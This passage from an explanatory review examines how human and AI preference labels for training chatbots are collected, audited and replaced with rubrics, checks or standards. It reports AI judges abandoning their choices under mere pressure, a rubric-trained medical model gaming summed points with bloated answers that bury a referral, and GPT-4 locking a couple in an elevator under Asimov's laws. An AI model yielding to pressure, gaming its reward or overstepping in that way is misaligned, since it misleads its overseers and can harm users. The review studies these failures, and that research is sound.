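The same data contain evidence of real judgments. Most raters' harm scores varied less within a theme than in random sets, so these raters were responding to the subject. Scores were also steadier for two clearly harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which 89% of raters scored within 15 points of each other, compared with 58% for the reactor prompts. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since scores near zero have little room to vary.

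A more demanding test is whether labels predict what people choose much later. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back about two years after the original study. Each participant wrote new prompts and chose between answers from four versions of a chatbot, without knowing which version wrote each answer.

| Version of the chatbot | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
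| Trained on PRISM labels and adapted to the participant's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM labels | 28.5% |
| No training on PRISM labels | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Training on the labels still helped two years later, which should not have happened if they had contained only momentary noise. Longer answers explain a good deal of the advantage, since each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 1.6. After the researchers adjusted for length, the version adapted to the participant kept a significant advantage over the untrained one, while the advantage of the version trained on everyone's labels shrank much more.

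When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with one's own earlier statement is easy, so this is weaker evidence than the blind choices. The same participants were less consistent when they both rated and ranked the same four conversations. Their ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The form of the question therefore affected their answers, but they still chose the same favorite most of the time.

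*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the original PRISM data to study what people reward. It compared 29,347 opening responses from 1,396 participants' conversations on 12 features, such as length, formatting and refusals. After correcting for multiple tests, it found stable differences between people on five of the features.

People differed most in how much they rewarded length. On average, raising a response's length by one standard deviation raised its score by 0.23 standard deviations, and this effect had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. The increase would be 0.06 for someone one standard deviation below the average effect and 0.40 for someone one standard deviation above it. These estimates depend on assumptions about how scores vary. A method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to rule out that everyone rewards length equally.

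Participants' comments support the finding. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they scored later conversations. An audit tests for this kind of agreement between related answers, which would be hard to explain if the scores were non-attitudes.

Chen and colleagues could not reliably estimate what each person rewarded. When they randomly split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.02. A correlation this low is compatible with stable individual preferences, because simulations that included stable differences of the estimated size produced correlations of at most 0.04. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is too little data to measure one person's taste.

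The data were much more useful for predicting the preferences people shared than for predicting how they differed. A model trained on other participants correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs from people it had never seen, compared with 50% by chance. Adding personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the shared pattern improved it by 1.11. Developers' labels may therefore be good enough to train a general reward model but not to tailor one to each user.

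All PRISM participants used the same slider, so accurate predictions don't show that people would choose the same responses under another protocol. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's 2022 reward model.

### Cost, inattention and other objections

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that auditing costs too much for large projects by calculating that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task at $0.50 per label would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They estimate that adding reworded questions would raise the overhead to 15–25%, and that a full study with retests and interviews would add at least 50% to the cost of the original labeling.

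The case for small audits is stronger still because their precision depends on the number of repeats and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. At $0.50 each, 400 repeats cost $200 and give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, whether the dataset has 10,000 labels or a million. Cost is a stronger objection to checking every rater or every item, which requires many more repeats.

Another objection is that the conflicts come from careless raters, not from raters who lack preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say that conflicts persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, but their appendices don't include this analysis. Inattention therefore remains a plausible explanation for some conflicts, especially the high scores for replies that merely repeated the prompt.

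An audit can test whether inattention explains inconsistent choices by including pairs with an obvious winner and showing them twice. If a rater is attentive 95% of the time and guesses otherwise, she will repeat her choice on about 95% of these pairs. If she repeats only 65% of her choices on questions about values, occasional lapses can't explain the difference unless she is less attentive on those questions. Developers could check her reading times to see whether she is. If inattention is the cause, they should give raters more time or better pay. They should leave out pairs on which attentive raters have no view.

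Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should not treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences as varying amounts of noise, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays the same. Statisticians may argue that a reward model with extra terms for unreliable raters and ambiguous items could handle both. The two approaches are compatible, because repeated and reworded items provide the data such a model would need to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

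Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that human preferences may matter less as developers turn to checkable tasks and AI-generated labels, but they point out that safety training, personalization and evaluation still rely on human judgments. They concede that nobody knows how widespread the problem is or how much it affects finished models. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used RLHF datasets seldom have the same person judge a response twice.

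## Changing how the training signal is produced

An audit can show that raters' choices depend on how a question is worded, but it doesn't fix the labels. Developers can document how they collected each label, ask raters for more careful judgments, or train on something other than human preferences. Each option removes some effects of the collection protocol and introduces others.

### Keeping a record with each label

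The cheapest option is to store details of how each label came about. For the rater who chose the sleep plan, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Anonymous ID | Check whether the same people keep dissenting |
| Instructions | Version 3 | Find labels to collect again if a rule changes |
| Question | "Which response is more helpful?" | Compare wordings |
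| Screen | Formatted text, plan on the left | Estimate the effects of layout and position |
| Time | 9 seconds | Spot choices made too fast to have read both responses |

The record changes no labels. It lets developers correct for some influences later, provided they also assigned the screens at random.

Outsiders need developers to publish the labeling instructions and state what the labels can be used for. A company could write, for example, that its labels show which answers US contractors chose when told to put helpfulness first, and that they shouldn't be used to estimate what the public considers safe. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that judgments specific to one group can look universal when developers don't name the group. Without such a statement, users may discover a dataset's limits late. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a 2024 audit of Anthropic's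 2022 data, found gaps in coverage, poorly defined concepts and quality problems when the dataset was already widely used.

Developers should also publish their corrections. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a study of an AI system that answers business questions from databases, lists all six defects its team found in its own scoring program. Three came from dividing by the wrong total. In one, the team counted refusals and requests for clarification as successes when calculating the cost per correct answer, which understated the cost for systems that often declined to answer. Agreement rates between raters can be miscalculated in the same way, because they depend on how developers count ties.

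### Asking raters to reflect

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman et al., 2026) tests reflexive annotating, a way of getting raters to examine how their background affects their judgments. Datasets such as PRISM record facts like each rater's age and gender, but Arzberger and colleagues object that these records don't show which facts, if any, mattered for a particular judgment.

The researchers recruited 30 people online. Participants first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had helped or hindered them. They then rated the fairness of two texts that the researchers had written to contain signs of gender discrimination: a job ad for a secretary and an ad for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted passages, tagged each one with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and explained why. Five participants later gave one-hour interviews.

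Participants tagged different aspects of their identity depending on the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she criticized the job ad for mentioning a male-dominated executive team, but her ethnicity when she criticized the beauty ad for implying that non-white skin is inferior. A fixed profile would have recorded the same facts about her both times. Another participant first called the job ad "very fair", which is the only answer an ordinary project would have kept, but then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent non-native speakers.

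The method also had drawbacks. Some participants found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to discuss their privilege, and a few wrote almost nothing. One participant criticized an ad for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage with her gender. Arzberger and colleagues also warn that detailed personal records could identify raters even without their names.

The reflections are also constructed. The early steps were meant to prime participants to connect their identity with their judgments, so the connections they made are poor evidence of how often identity affects ordinary labels. The study had no comparison group that rated the texts without reflecting, so it can't show whether reflection makes ratings more stable or better informed. Arzberger and colleagues would not consider the priming itself a flaw, since they think removing subjectivity is neither possible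 nor desirable. But a company that adopts the method should expect it to change the labels as well as explain them.

Participants took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so ratings of two texts cost about £4.80 per participant. Longer sessions would cost less per text because the introductory steps happen only once, but the method would still be far too expensive for a dataset of a million pairs. Arzberger and colleagues suggest using it only for high-stakes or morally complex questions.

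Wu recommends a less personal kind of deliberation, in which raters state their criteria before they choose. Before comparing two replies to the owner of a failing business, for example, a rater might write that the better one should say what to do about the debts without humiliating anyone. Since she hasn't recorded a choice yet, she can't be inventing this reason to defend one. But she may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words. Wu's experiments did not include this method. A company could test it by asking a random half of its raters to state their criteria first and comparing how often each half repeats its choices a week later.

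### Testing AI judges

Many projects use AI judges instead of human raters because the judges are cheap and can relabel a whole dataset whenever developers change the question. But the choice of model and the wording of its prompt become part of the collection protocol, and if a project uses a single judge, that judge's tendencies affect every label.

Wu tested whether AI judges keep track of their own choices better than people do. Fifteen models judged 200 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data and explained each choice. Wu then sent one of two follow-up messages. In the first, Wu calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. In the second, Wu correctly named the response the model had chosen but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider.

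Nine of the fifteen models accepted the mistake in the calm message at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the message applied pressure but gave no argument, the median model abandoned its choice 91.4% of the time. That median covers thirteen models because a coding error mixed the two messages for the other two.

The models could catch the calm mistake by checking it against their own explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only their choice, without reasons, four models accepted the mistake significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every mistake, so they must have had another way to detect it, such as rereading the two responses.

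The 91.4% happens to match the 91% of swaps that Wu's human participants failed to report, but nobody pressured those participants. In ordinary labeling, an AI judge gives one answer and nobody argues with it, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of AI labels are unreliable. The result matters when a prompt mentions somebody's opinion of the responses, or when several judges discuss them. Wu's models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not among the strongest available by the end of 2026.

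### Human decisions in UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (2023) is a widely used dataset whose labels come from GPT-4 instead of human raters. It contains about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), GPT-4 scored 255,864 answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score. Developers who train on pairs of answers must choose whether to rank them by the overall score or by the average of the four ratings.

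The developers of Zephyr, an open chatbot, used the overall score. In 2023, Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the examples by score and found answers that had received a 10 along with a very negative critique. It traced the bug to about 2,000 examples. The bug was noticeable because the critiques had been stored with the scores, which is a good reason to keep more than the final number.

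Argilla switched to the average of the four ratings while the dataset was being fixed, and the preferred response changed for about half of the prompts. Nearly all of this change must have come from the switch and not from the bug, as Wu claims, because 2,000 faulty examples could have affected at most about 3% of the prompts. Two unrelated ways of picking the best of four responses would disagree 75% of the time, compared with about half here, so the two kinds of score were related but far from interchangeable, even though the same judge had produced both.

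The switch made little difference to the benchmark results. According to its model card, Argilla's chatbot *notus-7b-v1* differs from Zephyr only in its preference data. It scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, it won 91.4% of the time and Zephyr won 90.6%. Either both ways of scoring the training data identify reasonably good answers, or these tests miss whatever differs between the two chatbots.

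*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis, used three other reward models to score 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback. The two general-purpose models agreed with the dataset's labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The first had not been trained on UltraFeedback, so its agreement didn't come just from learning those labels. The third, which scores only safety, agreed on 45.2%, slightly but significantly less than the 50% expected by chance.

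The analysis suggests that the labels reflect one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. But if most of the 500 prompts raised no safety issue, a safety model would have scored near 50% anyway, so only the shortfall of about five points below 50% is evidence of an actual conflict. Even without a conflict, the result is a good reason not to use these labels to train a model to be safe.

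### Turning a rubric into a reward

Instead of asking which response is better, developers can list what a good response should do. Such a list is called a rubric. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, describe one way to turn it into a reward. An AI judge marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The rubric score is the weighted average:

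rubric score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Suppose a user asks for sleep advice in under 50 words, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Sleep plan | Single sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical steps | 4 | Yes | Part |
| Suggests a clinician if the trouble persists | 3 | Yes | No |
| Is easy to take in at a glance | 3 | No | Yes |
| **Rubric score** | | **0.7** | **0.5** |

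The plan scores higher than the sentence. But if the developers move two points of weight from the second criterion to the third, the plan scores 0.5 and the sentence scores 0.7.

Weng and colleagues add two other scores. The judge rates the response as a whole out of 10, and a short program checks any requirement that code can test, such as the word limit. In their tests of how well the method ranks responses, the reward is the plain average of the three. Suppose the judge gives the plan 8 out of 10 and the sentence 6, and only the sentence is under 50 words. With the original weights, the rewards are

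plan: (0.7 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.5

sentence: (0.5 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.7

The word limit reverses the result because it counts as much as the entire rubric. That may be right for a user who asked for a short answer, but it depends on a formula somebody chose.

Weng and colleagues use no human preference labels, and GPT-5 writes their rubrics. People still chose the models, designed the templates and set the formula. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), human experts write the rubrics. They first read several responses and restate what the user wants and why, because a rubric based on a literal reading of "improve my Spanish" may reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Another expert might restate the same request differently, so rubric writers have discretion, as raters do.

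The exact weights don't always matter. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on training AI agents to behave safely, compared fixed weights with weights that an AI judge chose for each task. Across three models, safety differed by at most 3 points and usefulness by at most 1.

The rule for combining criteria can matter much more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics by adding up the points for each criterion. The model's score on a detailed medical checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. Adding up points had let the model miss the key decision and make up for it with easy points elsewhere.

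The researchers grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. With this change, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also removes a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. An AI judge assigned all these scores, so they don't directly show how patients or doctors would rate the answers. But AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

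A judge can also give credit for something the response doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit" and tests for it by removing the evidence a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still awards the point. For example, a developer could delete the line about seeing a clinician from the sleep plan and score the plan again.

### What automatic checks can settle

Software can check a response's length, format, and number of items, and whether it contains required or forbidden words. In mathematics and programming, developers can compare an answer with a known solution or run the generated code. Using the results of such checks as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It removes most of the problems with constructed labels because the results don't depend on who judges the response or how it is laid out on the screen.

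People still choose what to check, so the checks can miss problems. For example, a program can pass every test and then crash on an input nobody tried, and a response can meet the word limit by leaving out advice to see a clinician.

Such methods can help most with explicit requirements. With Weng and colleagues' full method, one AI judge's score rose by 19.4 points for ranking responses on how precisely they followed instructions, and by 6.2 points for ranking them on factual accuracy. No program can determine whether a reply is too blunt for a frightened business owner. Developers could write code to count sympathetic phrases, but the model would then learn to produce those phrases.

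For some questions, real outcomes would be better evidence than a rater's first impression. A sleep plan, for example, is better judged by whether users slept better after reading it. But someone would have to decide whether to ask them after a week or a year, and how to weigh better sleep against the trouble of following the plan.

### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems in general use, so measuring them better would not be enough. People derive their preferences from their values and reasons, and their preferences change as they learn, adapt to what is available and absorb the norms of the people around them. If someone wants one thing this year and another next year, her preferences alone can't settle which one an AI should satisfy.

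Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A chatbot's role is to be a good assistant. If a user can't decide whether to close a failing business, a good assistant explains the options without pretending to know which is best. If a user wants to hurt someone in anger, a good assistant may try to dissuade him, even though he would prefer help doing it.

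Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that RLHF already works roughly this way, although its developers describe it as learning preferences. A rater who picks the more "helpful" or less "harmful" response is judging which one better meets a criterion, not which one she would enjoy more. A model can then learn an approximation of that criterion from her label. They also accept that reward models can work well for narrow tasks in which people readily weigh one value against another, such as planning a trip.

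If they are right, constructed labels raise the same issue as raters extending a company's policy. Instructions that change the labels are acceptable if the instructions express the right standard, but unintended influences, such as a response's position, are still faults.

Someone also has to judge whether a response meets the standard. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 was asked to run an elevator under Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or allow one to come to harm. During an imaginary epidemic, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to protect them. Many people would say that this broke the first law, even though it was meant to follow it.

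He and colleagues then tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules and telling AI judges how to interpret them each made a panel of judges significantly more consistent. This is useful, but judges can still agree on a bad interpretation.

Stating a standard clearly doesn't show that it is the right one. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* points out that social science can clarify what a norm means and whom it covers, but can't by itself determine which norms should govern an AI, and that existing norms can be harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that decision to society, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly calls for fair deliberation among the people affected. The result of that deliberation may depend on who attends and how the organizers word the question.

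Because principles have to be interpreted, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes adding human decisions about example cases from a range of cultures. Collecting those decisions would be much like collecting preference labels, because someone would have to choose the cases, present them to people and record the answers. The main difference is that each decision would be tied to a principle, so anyone who disagreed with the decision could argue that it misapplied the principle.
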